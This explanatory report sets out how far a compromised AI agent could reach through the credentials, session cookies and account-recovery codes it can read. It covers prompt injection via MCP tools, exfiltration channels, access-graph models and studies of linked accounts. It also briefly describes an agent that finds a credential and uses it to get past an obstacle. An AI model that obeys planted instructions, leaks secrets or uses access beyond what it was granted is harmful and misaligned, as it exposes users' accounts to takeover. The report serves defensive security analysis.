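# How far a compromised AI agent can reach through stored credentials and account recovery

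## Why read access can become account access

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell on a laptop, a web browser or a connected mailbox. To be useful, it has to see much of what its user sees, and some of that material can be used to get into accounts. Configuration files hold keys to online services, browsers hold the cookies that keep people logged in, and mailboxes receive password-reset messages. A coding agent usually has access to whatever is on the developer's machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists a remote-login key, an access token for the code host GitHub, a cloud profile and a publishing token for a software registry, all usable "from any machine".

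A compromised agent is one that acts against its user's interests because of planted text, malicious code or its own misdirected pursuit of a task. Its reach is everything that someone could read or change by starting from what the agent can read, either directly or through further accounts. Security teams also call this the blast radius.

A copied credential works from somewhere else and keeps working after the user has shut the agent down. Discussions of agents going wrong usually focus on damage such as a deleted folder or an overwritten database, which stays within the systems the agent's tools can touch. People tend to notice that damage, and a backup often undoes it. The remedies for a copied credential are revocation, which makes it stop working, and rotation, which replaces it with a new one. Both require somebody to know which credentials the agent saw.

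### How a service recognises a user

A password works for anybody who knows it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the identity rules for federal agencies. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids services from making users change passwords on a schedule. A service must force a change only when there is evidence of compromise, so a password copied without anyone noticing can keep working for years.

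A second factor is an additional proof of identity, often possession of a particular phone. The service may send a code to the phone, or an app may compute one from a stored seed. The code expires within minutes, but the seed lasts as long as the authenticator that holds it, and anyone with a copy of the seed can generate the same codes. Passkeys avoid this problem by keeping a private key on the user's device and using it to sign a fresh challenge at each login, so there is no reusable string to copy. However, they also require a human gesture every time. Ganesan points out that an agent working alone cannot supply that gesture, so agents fall back on strings that anyone can copy.

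After login, the service gives the browser a session cookie so that the user doesn't have to supply these proofs again at every click. The cookie is a random string that the browser returns with each request, and the service treats whoever returns it as the user. The session lasts until the user logs out or a time limit passes. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sort logins into three grades by the strength of the proof, and under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) a session should inherit the grade of the login that opened it. Someone who copies the cookie can therefore use a session opened with a second factor without supplying that factor.

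Most such cookies are bearer tokens. Under the standard definition, in Jones and Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012), anyone who holds a bearer token can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key. API keys, the strings that services issue to programs, are normally bearer tokens too. Some services call them personal access tokens when they represent a particular person. GitHub automatically revokes any valid token that someone pushes to a public repository, according to its *Token expiration and revocation* page. If the token leaks privately, its owner or someone else who finds it has to get it revoked.

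OAuth replaced the practice of giving passwords to third parties. A user who wanted a printing service to fetch pictures from a photo site would give the service their photo site password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The printing service had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other third party that had it. With OAuth, the user approves a request at the photo site, and the printing service receives an access token. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the list of actions and data it permits. A token for a user's Google calendar, for instance, does not give access to their contacts.

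Access tokens are usually short-lived, so the application often also gets a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. This makes the refresh token more valuable to an attacker than an access token. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, warns in its 2025 OAuth security guidance that a refresh token represents all the access the user granted to that application, and that an attacker who replays one can obtain new access tokens.

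Whether a thief can use a stolen refresh token depends on the application it was issued to. An application on a company's own server can hold a secret and must authenticate itself when it refreshes, so the token alone is not enough. An application installed on a laptop cannot reliably keep a secret, so the IETF requires one of two protections. The authorization server may bind the refresh token to a private key on one device, making it a key-bound token, or it may issue a new refresh token at every use and cancel the old one. With the second method, if a thief and the real application both use the same token, one of them presents a cancelled token and the server revokes the live one, although it cannot tell which of them is the thief. This detects a theft only after both have used the token.

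Single sign-on lets a user log in to one service with an account at another, the identity provider. The identity provider confirms who the user is, and the service opens its own session. NIST notes that the two sessions end independently. Logging out at the identity provider leaves the service's session running, and when the service's session expires, a session still open at the identity provider may start a new one without another login. A copied cookie from the identity provider is therefore more useful to an attacker than a cookie from any one service behind it.

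All of this needs a way back in for the user who has lost a password or a phone. That is the recovery flow, and NIST recognises four methods:

- a code that the user saved earlier
- a code that the service sends to an address on file
- a code that goes to a trusted contact
- a repeat of the original identity check

NIST bans email for sending second-factor codes but allows it for recovery codes. One emailed code is enough to recover an account with single-factor login. Recovering an account with two-factor login takes two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login method that still works, or a new identity check. Requiring separate proofs protects an account less when a single agent can see several of them.

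How long a copy stays useful varies widely. In the table, the eight-hour and one-year figures come from GitHub, and the other time limits come from NIST.

| Credential | Who can use a copy | How long the copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Anyone, if the service asks for no second factor | Until the user changes it |
| Code sent to a phone at login | Anyone who also has the password | Once, within 10 minutes |
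| Session cookie | Anyone, unless the service ties the session to a device | Until logout or timeout: at most 30 days, 24 hours or 12 hours, from the weakest grade of login to the strongest |
| API key or personal access token | Anyone, within its permissions | Until its expiry date, if it has one, or revocation; in some cases also until a year passes without use |
| OAuth access token | Anyone, within its scope, unless it is key-bound | Often hours; eight by default for one common type |
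| OAuth refresh token | Anyone, unless it is key-bound or the application must authenticate itself | As long as the service chooses |
| Identity provider's session cookie | Anyone, at the services the user reaches through it | Until that session ends; sessions opened from it may last longer |
| Recovery code sent by email | Anyone who can read the mailbox, if the account needs no further proof | At most 24 hours |
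| Saved recovery code | Anyone who finds it, if the account needs no further proof | Until someone uses or replaces it |

The NIST figures are maximums for government services, and commercial services set their own limits. CircleCI capped new tokens at one year because it considers tokens that never expire a security risk, but it left existing tokens working (*New Expiry Requirements for Personal API Tokens*). Google's refresh tokens expire after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), so a token in regular use can presumably last indefinitely. IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft that would let servers tell applications how long a grant lasts, explicitly allows grants with no fixed upper limit.

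Many people change their password first after a scare, but how much this helps depends on the service. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* says that applications that read the user's mail lose access when the password changes, until the user logs in to them again. The IETF guidance permits servers to revoke refresh tokens at a password change but does not require it.

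### Three starting positions

Which of these credentials matter depends on what the agent can access. An agent that reads files can see a folder or a whole disk. The credentials it finds there tend to be long-lived, such as API keys in settings files, refresh tokens that installed applications have stored, and perhaps a list of saved recovery codes, which NIST intends people to keep offline on paper.

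A mailbox or browser agent works inside services where the user is already logged in. It sees recovery codes as they arrive, along with everything else the open sessions display. Services can prevent scripts on a page from reading session cookies, as NIST recommends, so an agent that sees the page may not be able to read its cookie. But if the agent can also click, it has little need to read the cookie, because the browser sends it automatically.

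An agent with an outward channel is either of these plus some way to send data out. The channel could be an email tool or the ability to post a public comment. Fetching a web page may also work, because the request itself carries data to whoever runs the site. Sending data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that combining private data, content that an attacker can write and a means of external communication lets an attacker steal from the user.

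A secret can end up in other places even when the agent has no outward channel. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key that enters an agent's working text spreads into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Anyone who can later read those copies has the key too.

### What "read-only" limits

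A read-only agent has tools that let it view data but not change it, so it cannot delete a folder or send a payment. This restriction applies only to the agent's tools, and a credential has separate permissions, which the service set when issuing it.

Suppose an agent's only permission is to read one project folder, and a settings file in that folder contains a token that can change every repository the token's owner has. The agent cannot change the repositories, but anyone who receives the token can, because the code host checks the token and not how it was obtained. Similarly, an agent that can only read mail cannot reset a password, but an outsider can request the reset and then needs only the code sent to the mailbox.

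The credentials an agent can read are a better guide to its reach than its list of permitted actions. The relevant details are each credential's scope and remaining life, whether it is key-bound, and whether the agent has a channel for sending it out. Hiding credentials from the agent helps limit its reach, but Kenney and colleagues stress that an agent holding no secrets can still carry out a destructive operation that it has authority to perform.

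### How an agent comes to be compromised

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text can sit in an email, a web page, a bug report or a file bundled with software. It works because a language model receives both the user's request and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Kenney and colleagues conclude that no published defence fully prevents it.

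Agents get a lot of this text through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect them to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions, such as reading an issue or posting a comment, as tools the model can call. The server often needs a credential for that service, and the credential may be stored in a configuration file on the user's machine. The content the server returns may come from strangers.

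An attacker can reach an agent's stored credentials through planted text or through malicious code on the same machine, such as a script that runs when a developer installs a tampered software package. Ganesan treats the two as separate adversaries. The distinction matters because planted text has to work through the model, whereas code running with the user's privileges can read tokens directly off the disk. A defence that only keeps secrets out of the model's view does not stop such code. Credentials can also be misused without an attacker, when the agent hits an obstacle, finds a credential that would get it past, and uses it. Kenney and colleagues list ordinary model error alongside injection among the triggers of misuse.

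### Possible reach, observed reach and harm

Possible reach is what the connections between accounts and credentials would allow someone to get into. Observed reach is what an attacker, a tester or an agent demonstrably got into. Harm is what followed, such as stolen money, published data or a locked-out owner. These can differ widely, because a key found in a file may have expired long ago, and someone holding dozens of live tokens may try only a few. Kenney and colleagues apply this distinction to a hosting platform's report of unauthorised access to stored secrets. They take the report to show that the platform regarded the credentials as potentially exposed, but do not infer that anyone took or abused them all.

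Researchers use formal models, such as the account access graph (a diagram whose arrows show what gives access to what), to work out how far an attacker could reach. Studies of real people's accounts supply the connections to put into these models, and audits of websites check whether logins and recovery flows behave as the models assume. None of this evidence measures how often attackers use the available routes.

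Records of account hijackings and reports of breaches show routes that people took, and sometimes the harm as well, but much of that record involves human intruders using ordinary malware. An intruder who has copied a cookie is in much the same position as one who received it from an agent, so this evidence applies reasonably well to what happens after a leak. It is much less useful for judging how readily an agent leaks. Incident reports about agents exist because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. Experiments can measure a rate, under conditions the experimenters chose. Security vendors also publish very large counts of exposed secrets, but these depend on what the detector is built to flag, and do not by themselves establish that a key still worked or that anyone used it.

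## Graph models of how access spreads

The simplest way to estimate an agent's possible reach is to list what it has permission to open. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, describes methods that define the blast radius as every resource a user or program can access in a permission graph. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that when an agent delegates work to a helper, and each handover can only narrow the permissions, the helper's maximum blast radius stays within the delegating agent's. An attacker who takes over the helper is limited to the helper's own permissions and damage budget.

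However, a permission list can leave out credentials that lie inside the permitted material, such as a cloud key in a folder that the helper may read. *Bounded Agents* assigns each resource a number for the damage it could contribute, but that number can account for the key only if whoever assigns it knows the key is there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses a broader definition, which covers everything one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorization decision is required, including credentials, delegated tokens and any service that will act for the agent. Calculating this requires a model in which each thing an attacker reaches may give access to others.

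### The account access graph

*User account access graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first formal model of one person's whole setup, including accounts, devices, credentials, keys and documents. Each of these is a vertex in a graph, and an arrow from one vertex to another means that having the first helps someone get the second.

Every arrow has a colour. To gain access to a vertex, an attacker needs the starting points of all the arrows of any one colour that point at it. Formally, the graph is a triple (V, E, C), where V is the set of vertices, C is the set of colours, and E is a set of arrows (u, v, c), each with a start u, a target v and a colour c. Colours only group arrows that share a target, so a blue arrow into a phone is unrelated to a blue arrow into a bank account.

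Most of the credentials described earlier can be drawn directly in this kind of graph. A bearer token is a single arrow, because the token alone is enough to gain access. A key-bound token needs two arrows of the same colour, one from the token and one from the device that holds the private key. Two-factor login also needs two arrows of the same colour, and a recovery flow adds arrows in another colour.

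Reach is the set that results from a short procedure:

1. Start with the set S of everything the attacker already has.
2. Find a vertex outside S that has at least one colour for which every incoming arrow of that colour starts inside S.
3. Add that vertex to S and look again.
4. Stop when no vertex qualifies.

S can only grow, so the procedure stops after at most as many additions as there are vertices. The order of additions doesn't affect the result, because adding one vertex never disqualifies another.

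Adding an access route can therefore never shrink anyone's reach. Cooper (2024) gives an example in *PyTac*, an Edinburgh student project on these graphs. A phone opens with the handset plus either a password or a fingerprint. Adding a method that requires all three provides little extra security, because the two older methods still work. Similarly, two-factor login limits an attacker only if the service also closes the routes that need just one factor, including any in the recovery flow.

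The graph can also be read backwards, from an account to what an attacker would need to get into it. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) does this with access sets, which are minimal sets of vertices that are enough to get into an account, directly or through other accounts. In one of the paper's graphs, every access set for a bank account contains a PIN that no other vertex gives access to. One set consists of that PIN, the owner's fingerprint and the locked phone. An attacker who has taken everything else in the graph still has to get the PIN from somewhere outside it. For an agent, it matters a great deal whether the user has typed such a PIN into a file, because that adds an arrow from the file to the PIN.

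### A phone, text messages and a mailbox

Hammann and colleagues, who used these graphs to interview 20 people about their accounts, explain the notation with a small example. The locked phone and the unlocked phone are separate vertices. Getting to the unlocked phone requires the locked phone and either a fingerprint or a PIN. The lock screen displays incoming text messages in full, so an arrow goes from the locked phone to the text messages.

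The mail account also has two vertices. "Mail" is full control, which the owner normally gets with a password and can recover with a text message. "Mail basic" is an open session, which the unlocked phone provides because the owner stays logged in there. Full control also gives access to the open session, but there is no arrow in the other direction because some critical features, such as changing the password, may be unavailable from an open session until the user enters a credential again.

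Suppose a thief has the locked phone but neither the PIN nor the fingerprint. The text messages join the thief's set first, because the thief can read them on the locked phone. The unlocked phone can't be added, because every way of unlocking it requires something the thief lacks. Text message recovery then adds full control of the mail account, which in turn adds the open mail session. Nothing else can be added after that, so the thief ends up controlling the mailbox while the phone is still locked.

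Other starting points give quite different results:

| What the attacker starts with | What the procedure adds |
|---|---|
| Mail password | Full control of mail, open mail session |
| Locked phone | Text messages, full control of mail, open mail session |
| Locked phone and its PIN | Text messages, unlocked phone, full control of mail, open mail session |
| Text messages only | Full control of mail, open mail session |
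| Fingerprint only | Nothing |
| Open mail session only | Nothing |

The last row represents an agent in a logged-in mailbox. In this small graph the agent gains no further access, but only because the graph contains no other accounts. An open session displays password-reset messages, so the recovery arrows into other accounts can start at "Mail basic". In one participant's graph, an open session in one mailbox was enough to gain full control of a second mailbox through account recovery. An agent that leaks what it reads can therefore give an outsider more control over the accounts that can be recovered through a mailbox than over the mailbox itself.

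That participant's graph also contained a cycle, because the second mailbox led back to an open session in the first. Cycles do not affect the procedure, which never adds a vertex twice. However, if each vertex in a cycle is enough to reach the next, anyone who gets into one part of the cycle can reach the rest. The accounts in it are then only as secure as the least protected one.

### Backdoors

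Hammann and colleagues draw recovery methods as dashed arrows to distinguish them from normal logins. They say an account has a backdoor, relative to a particular attacker, if that attacker can compromise it using at least one recovery method but not with normal logins alone. The recovery method may belong to the account itself or to a connected account. The formal definition in *User account access graphs* also uses scores for the strength of each method.

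Applying the informal definition means calculating reach twice with the procedure above, first with only the normal login arrows and then with all arrows. Any account that appears only in the second result has a backdoor for that attacker.

The starting set depends on the attacker, and the 2022 study considered four. The first can intercept text messages, for instance by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. The second has passwords, the third can get weak secrets such as the answers to security questions, and the fourth steals devices but knows no secrets. In the phone example, the mail account has a backdoor for both the interceptor and the thief. Hiding messages on the lock screen would close the backdoor for the thief but not for the interceptor.

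A backdoor usually passes on to connected accounts. Suppose the owner of a mail account also uses it to log in to a shop through single sign-on. An attacker who intercepts a text message can use it to recover the mail account and then enter the shop by its normal login. The shop therefore has a backdoor for this attacker too, even if it has no recovery flow of its own, because the attacker could not have logged in without first recovering the mail account. The shop cannot find this weakness by checking its own login page. The backdoor does not pass on to an account that the attacker could have entered by normal logins anyway.

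None of these four attackers is an AI agent, but the definition works for any starting set. If an agent has only an open mail session, any account that can be recovered with a single emailed code has a backdoor. Every account that the user enters through that one also has a backdoor, unless the agent already had a normal way in.

A check for backdoors will not flag an API key in a settings file, because a key is a normal access method and an attacker who uses one needs no backdoor. Nor will it flag an account that someone enters with a stolen password. The check finds only accounts whose recovery flow exposes them to additional attackers, not everything an attacker can reach.

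Removing recovery routes would eliminate backdoors, but it would also make owners more likely to lose their accounts permanently. *User account access graphs* covers both problems, and the same graph can show what an owner could still reach after losing a phone.

### Access that changes during an attack

The original graph shows access at a single moment, but an intruder inside an account can change its recovery address or remove the owner's login methods. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cover such changes. Its graph records who currently has access to each vertex and uses named access methods, such as "PIN", instead of colours.

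The model can therefore distinguish between having access and being able to get it. Walker (2023), in *Graph-Driven Security*, an Edinburgh master's thesis that implements part of the model, gives the example of an adversary who has a locked phone and its PIN but cannot pass its face recognition. The adversary can get access to the unlocked phone by entering the PIN, but does not have that access until they enter it.

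The model has a small set of operations:

- A participant can gain access to a vertex if the graph contains a route that they are able to use.
- A participant can discover access without any route in the graph.
- A participant can lose access.
- Participants can create an account, or delete one that they have access to.
- Someone with access to an account can add a new access method to it or remove an existing one.

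A tactic is a short program built from these operations. It can run them in sequence, try an alternative when one fails, and check the current state, such as whether the attacker has a given account. A tactic either succeeds or fails. The same language can describe defences, so an analyst can run an attack and then the owner's response to it.

Under these rules, an attacker must already have an account to add an access method to it, so adding one does not immediately extend the attacker's reach, but it can make that reach last longer. An attacker who adds their own recovery address can still get back in after the owner changes the password. The owner has to find and remove every added method, and may be unable to if the attacker has removed the owner's methods first.

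A read-only agent in this model can discover credentials, but it cannot add or remove access methods. Whoever receives the credentials can do both.

Arnaboldi and colleagues applied the model to attacks that became public in 2023, including thefts in which someone took an iPhone and knew its PIN. According to Walker, the phone and PIN were enough to recover every part of the owner's Apple account. Arnaboldi and colleagues compared this with Google accounts on Android phones and, according to Cooper, showed that the attack would not work there. An appendix to *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* attributes the iPhone's weakness mainly to how many other accounts the PIN opened. Android owners could lock individual apps with a separate PIN, password or pattern, although some brands required the same one for all locked apps. An app lock adds a condition for access, but it helps only owners who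 turn it on and choose a secret other than the phone's PIN. The comparison describes the phones as they were in 2023.

A tactic written in this language can give different results in different tools. Cooper found that the formal rules conflict with how the iPhone case study uses alternatives. Under the rules, a tactic never finishes if it attempts an operation whose conditions are not met. In the case study, this is an ordinary failure and the tactic moves on to the alternative. Cooper's tool follows the case study. Walker's tool checks every condition against the state as it was before the tactic began, so a step that relies on access gained earlier in the same tactic must go in a separate tactic.

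### Identity snowballs in organisations

An attacker who controls one person's computer in a company may also find other people's credentials on it. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) introduced the term "identity snowball attack" for an intrusion that spreads by using such credentials to take over more computers. When an employee logs in, the computer gets a ticket from a central login server and stores it, so that it can act for the employee without asking for the password again. An attacker who controls the computer can use the ticket to take over any other machine that the employee administers. Those machines may hold other people's tickets, which the attacker can use in the same way.

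The researchers modelled the spread of access as a graph of machines, accounts and security groups, with arrows for logins, group memberships, and the administrative rights that accounts and groups have over machines. An attacker can follow any arrow on its own, so the graph does not need colours to mark arrows that are required together. The attacker can reach every machine that lies on a path from the starting point.

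The researchers built the graph for one organisation from 8.5 days of data collected in March 2007. It contained 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million arrows. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 others. For confidentiality, the researchers did not report exact counts of reachable machines above 1,000.

This calculation ignored login times and assumed that employees keep logging in to the same machines, so an attacker who waits will eventually get their tickets. To check how much this mattered, the researchers also modelled a case that favoured the defender, in which every ticket disappeared immediately after login and no logins happened beyond those in the data. Starting from 100 random machines, the median attack still reached more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

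The Heat-ray tool looks for a small number of arrows whose removal would break the graph apart. It suggests these removals to an administrator and learns from the administrator's decisions which changes are practical. After ten rounds, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines could still be used to reach more than 1,000 others. In less than three hours, the researchers had marked 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals as practical.

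Simpler rules did much worse with the same number of proposals. Removing administrative rights from the groups with the most members and machines left 503 starting points. Restricting the most powerful accounts to a single machine each left 776, and applying both rules left 240. The harm a credential can do depends partly on whose other credentials are stored on the machines it opens, and rules based on each account or group separately cannot reflect this.

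All of these are calculations on a graph. At the time, the researchers knew of no identity snowball attack against a large enterprise's internal network, although attackers had used similar methods across several institutions in 2004.

### The Los Alamos threshold

In *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014) studied how reach depends on the number of credentials stored on each computer. Their data covered 708,304,516 successful logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory over nine months, involving 11,362 users and 22,284 computers. Their experiments used two ten-hour workdays of this data, each with about 8,000 users and 10,000 computers.

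Their graph has an undirected link between a user and a computer if the user logged in there during the period. The researchers measured risk by the size of the largest connected component, which is the largest group of users and computers in which a chain of links connects any two members. If the network splits into many small groups, an attacker moving between computers with stolen credentials stays inside one group.

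To understand what determines the size of these groups, they used a simple random model. It has n computers and m users, and each computer stores the credentials of exactly d users chosen at random. The behaviour of the model depends on the quantity

d(d − 1)n/m

In a network of n computers, each computer stores d credentials, which belong to m users. An attacker who reaches a computer with one credential finds d − 1 others there, each stored on about dn/m other computers. Each computer therefore leads to about (d − 1)dn/m new computers on average. The spread tends to die out if this number is below 1, while above 1 each step tends to lead to more computers than the last.

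In large random graphs with a value below 1, the largest group almost certainly grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Above 1, the largest group almost certainly contains a fixed share of the graph, while all the other groups stay small.

With n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the quantity becomes d(d − 1)/10, which is 0.6 for d = 3, 1.2 for d = 4 and 2 for d = 5. The change should therefore come when the limit rises from three credentials to four, which takes the quantity past 1. When the researchers generated random graphs of this size, the largest group had close to zero members at d = 3 and about 4,000 at d = 5, counting both users and computers.

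The researchers chose these numbers to roughly resemble the laboratory, which had around 10,000 users. On a typical day, about 9,000 of its 10,000 computers had only one user each. An attacker on one of those computers finds no other user's credentials to spread with, so the researchers modeled only the other 1,000.

They then imposed limits on the real data. When a new user logged in to a computer that had reached its limit, the computer dropped the oldest credential. Limiting computers alone made the largest group smaller, but the group grew steadily as the limit rose, with no sudden jump. Getting it below a tenth of its unrestricted size would have required a limit of two credentials per computer, which the researchers considered impractical.

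This is because some accounts, often automated ones that do backups or monitoring, log in to a very large number of computers. Even if each computer stores only a few credentials, the credential of such an account appears on many of them and connects them. The random model has no accounts like this.

The jump appeared when the researchers also limited how many computers could hold each user's credential. With both limits set to 3, the largest group on the first workday had 26 computers and 34 users. With both set to 5, it had 1,476 computers, about 15% of those active that day, and 962 users. A small policy change can therefore greatly affect reach near the threshold but may have little effect further from it.

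An AI agent that uses one shared account on many machines would presumably act like the laboratory's automated accounts. Limiting what each machine stores would then help less than giving each agent its own credential. The researchers did not test this, and their second limit may be hard to apply. They also assumed that people would behave the same way under the limits, although users would probably have to log in more often.

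### Where the models go wrong

Undirected graphs can overstate how far an attacker can reach. Suppose a support account can log in to 500 laptops without leaving a reusable credential on any of them. An attacker with the support credential can reach every laptop, but an attacker who compromises one laptop can't use it to reach the support account or the other laptops. An undirected graph would still put all 500 laptops in one connected group. Dunagan and colleagues describe this kind of login, in which the remote machine receives a ticket that it cannot use anywhere else. The Los Alamos records include both network and in-person logins, and some of their links may work in only one direction.

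*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how a compromise spreads between AI agents. One part of the model ignores the direction of links, on the grounds that the expected final extent from a random starting point in a sparse random graph follows the same equation with or without directions. This holds when links are random, but real access is often lopsided, as with the support account. For a particular agent, the result also depends on where the compromise starts, which an average over random starting points does not capture.

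A compromise can still reach very far when the graph has directions. Heat-ray used a directed graph and found very large reach from almost every machine. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) also used directions, mapping which machines' administrator accounts had rights on which other machines and then adding active logins. The machines that best spread a compromise were often unremarkable individually, but their connections gave them access across much of the network.

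Most of these models also leave out effort and the chance of getting caught. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019), for instance, defines reachability as the fraction of machines an attacker can reach by repeated steps, so a machine ten steps away counts the same as one that is one step away. Hagberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who must steal several credentials in turn is more likely to be detected, but the size of a connected group does not reflect the length of the route. Some versions of the account access graph attach a strength score to each method, as *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) does, but even these give no probability that an attacker will succeed.

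The attacker also has to find the route. Dunagan and colleagues had the organisation's complete security configuration, and they note that a real intruder might miss some paths. They argue that defenders have to treat those paths as open anyway. This is sensible for defence, but the resulting figures measure possible reach and probably exceed what most attackers would achieve. An agent that can search a whole disk or mailbox quickly may come closer to the calculated reach than a person would, although none of these studies measured that.

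Missing arrows have the opposite effect. Hammann and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not try to list every account. The information is hard to collect even when the user cooperates. *SERAPH Web Application*, a student project at INSA Rennes, asks the public to contribute access methods for different services because recovery methods in particular are hard to list. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, an ETH Zurich thesis, proposes building the graph from the user's data exports and email archive. A mailbox agent can read much of the same archive, so anyone who receives the archive's contents may be able to draw a more complete graph than the user has.

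*SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) models how personal information displayed in one account can serve as proof of identity at another. A graph that includes only passwords, devices and recovery addresses omits this connection, even though an agent with view-only access to the first account could read the information.

A store of mixed secrets is also hard to represent in a graph. *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025), from the security company SpecterOps, describes a client's secret scanner, nicknamed a "credential watering hole", that held credentials for many separate systems. The testers needed only one type of secret to reach their objective, but the scanner could have held many others. An analyst must either draw arrows only for the secrets seen so far, which may be too few, or draw one for every type that might appear there, which is almost certainly too many. A developer's home folder poses the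 same problem for anyone assessing a coding agent.

Even a complete graph goes out of date. *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) describes the accounts of people and organisations as constantly evolving, because services add and remove login methods and users change their choices. A new token in a settings file can extend an agent's reach even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

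Agents can also influence each other without sharing any credentials. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* therefore uses two layers of links. One covers technical connections such as shared credentials and tools, and the other records which agents can supply text that other agents read. Through the second kind of link, a compromised agent can make a request that appears authorised, and another agent may carry it out with its own legitimate permissions. An account access graph of the compromised agent's credentials would show no route to the systems that the second agent can change.

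## Studies of how people's accounts are connected

Graph methods can only find connections that are included in the graph, and few people could map their own accounts from memory. Hammann and colleagues therefore interviewed 20 people about their setups in February and March 2020. The participants were aged 19 to 40 and were recruited through an online platform and posters on two university campuses. The interviewer asked which devices they used and how they unlocked them, where they kept their passwords, and how they could log in to each account or recover it. Participants who were unsure could check their account settings. The interviewer then drew the graph, searched it for backdoors and discussed the result with the participant.

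The graphs had between 30 and 59 vertices, including accounts, devices and passwords. In eleven graphs, all the vertices were linked in a single group. Seven people's graphs contained a total of nine cycles, and in five of these, access to each element alone was enough to open the next. Three of the five were pairs of mailboxes that served as each other's recovery address. In the other two, a password manager and a cloud service each gave access to the other.

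Every participant had a device with an open session in at least one account that could help open others, such as a mailbox or an account used for single sign-on. The number of such accounts ranged from one to six, with an average of 3.3. The interviewer asked only about these accounts, so the total number of open sessions was probably much higher.

Eighteen people used text messages as a second factor or for recovery, and eight of them let the lock screen display the messages. As a result, attackers who could intercept texts often had a backdoor, and in some setups phone thieves did too. The researchers found none for attackers who could only get weak secrets, because the few services that used security questions often required other steps too.

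### What sits at the centre

The researchers also calculated a centrality score, which measures how much each vertex contributes to opening the rest of the graph. It builds on the access sets introduced earlier. For a vertex u, the score is

score(u) = Σ 1/|S|

where the sum covers every access set S that contains u, for every vertex in the graph. A vertex that opens an account alone gets a full point for it, while one that needs two others gets a third of a point. Every vertex also gets one point for itself.

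The bank account from the earlier example had three access sets that included its PIN. One paired the PIN with the unlocked phone, and the other two each combined it with two other vertices. The PIN's score was therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 2.17. A social media account in the same graph scored 3, because it alone was enough to open itself, its own open session and a second social media account. The score counts routes without weighting them by what the accounts are worth, so a social media account can score higher than a bank PIN.

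A vertex can also have a high score but open little by itself. Another participant kept 16 passwords in a password manager, whose encrypted file was in cloud storage. The manager's master password had by far the highest score in that graph, but it was useless without the file. Several of the participant's devices were logged in to the cloud storage, so an agent with full use of one of them could have fetched the file and would then have needed only the master password to read the 16 passwords.

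In 14 of the 20 setups, the most central vertex was a device, and in eight of those it was the phone. Devices scored highly because they held open sessions and saved passwords. In three other setups, the most central vertex was a password for a mailbox or another account with many links. In two more, it was a password that led into a large cycle, and in the last, it was a fingerprint that unlocked all three of the participant's devices.

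Most of these devices had a lock, which gives some protection against a thief, but an agent usually works on a device that its user has already unlocked. The finding about devices therefore applies quite directly to an agent with access to a whole computer. It applies much less to an agent confined to one folder, which has only part of the access that the device vertex represents.

*Generating Account Access Graphs Using Open-Source Intelligence Data* (Tajali, 2024), an Edinburgh student project with ten participants, found that mailboxes were the most connected credentials. Each person's best-connected email address had between 7 and 22 links. This is a rough measure of reach, because some links reflected login methods that a service supports rather than the participant's own settings. Whether reading the mailbox is enough to get into a linked account depends on the service. But *The 2FA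 Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025) cites earlier audits that found 80% to 89% of websites supported password resets by email.

### Lines and loops between mailboxes

Many people have several mailboxes and can use one to recover another. In *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?*, Kraus, Švidroňová and Stobert (2021) studied these links among 23 students at a Czech university in early 2020. The students logged in to their mailboxes, wrote down the recovery and forwarding settings, and ranked the accounts by importance. They then drew the connections on a whiteboard and discussed them with the researchers.

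The students listed 138 email accounts, an average of six each. Of these, 41 had no recovery or forwarding links, and the rest formed 27 separate maps of two to eight accounts. The researchers looked for three patterns in the maps:

- **Line:** one account recovers to a second, which may recover to a third. There were 23 of these, mostly short.
- **Loop:** typically, two accounts recover to each other. Seven students had one.
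- **Star:** several accounts recover to the same one. Five students had one.

Access spreads in the opposite direction to the recovery settings. If a main mailbox sends its recovery messages to an old one, someone who can read the old mailbox may be able to take over the main one. In a loop, where two accounts recover each other, an intruder can start from either. In a star, where several accounts recover through a central one, the central account may open all the others.

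In four of the maps, the students considered the last account in the line unimportant. They often described such accounts as old, rarely visited or full of spam. A user might connect an agent to a mailbox like this without much thought because it contains little worth reading, but it may receive the codes that open the main mailbox.

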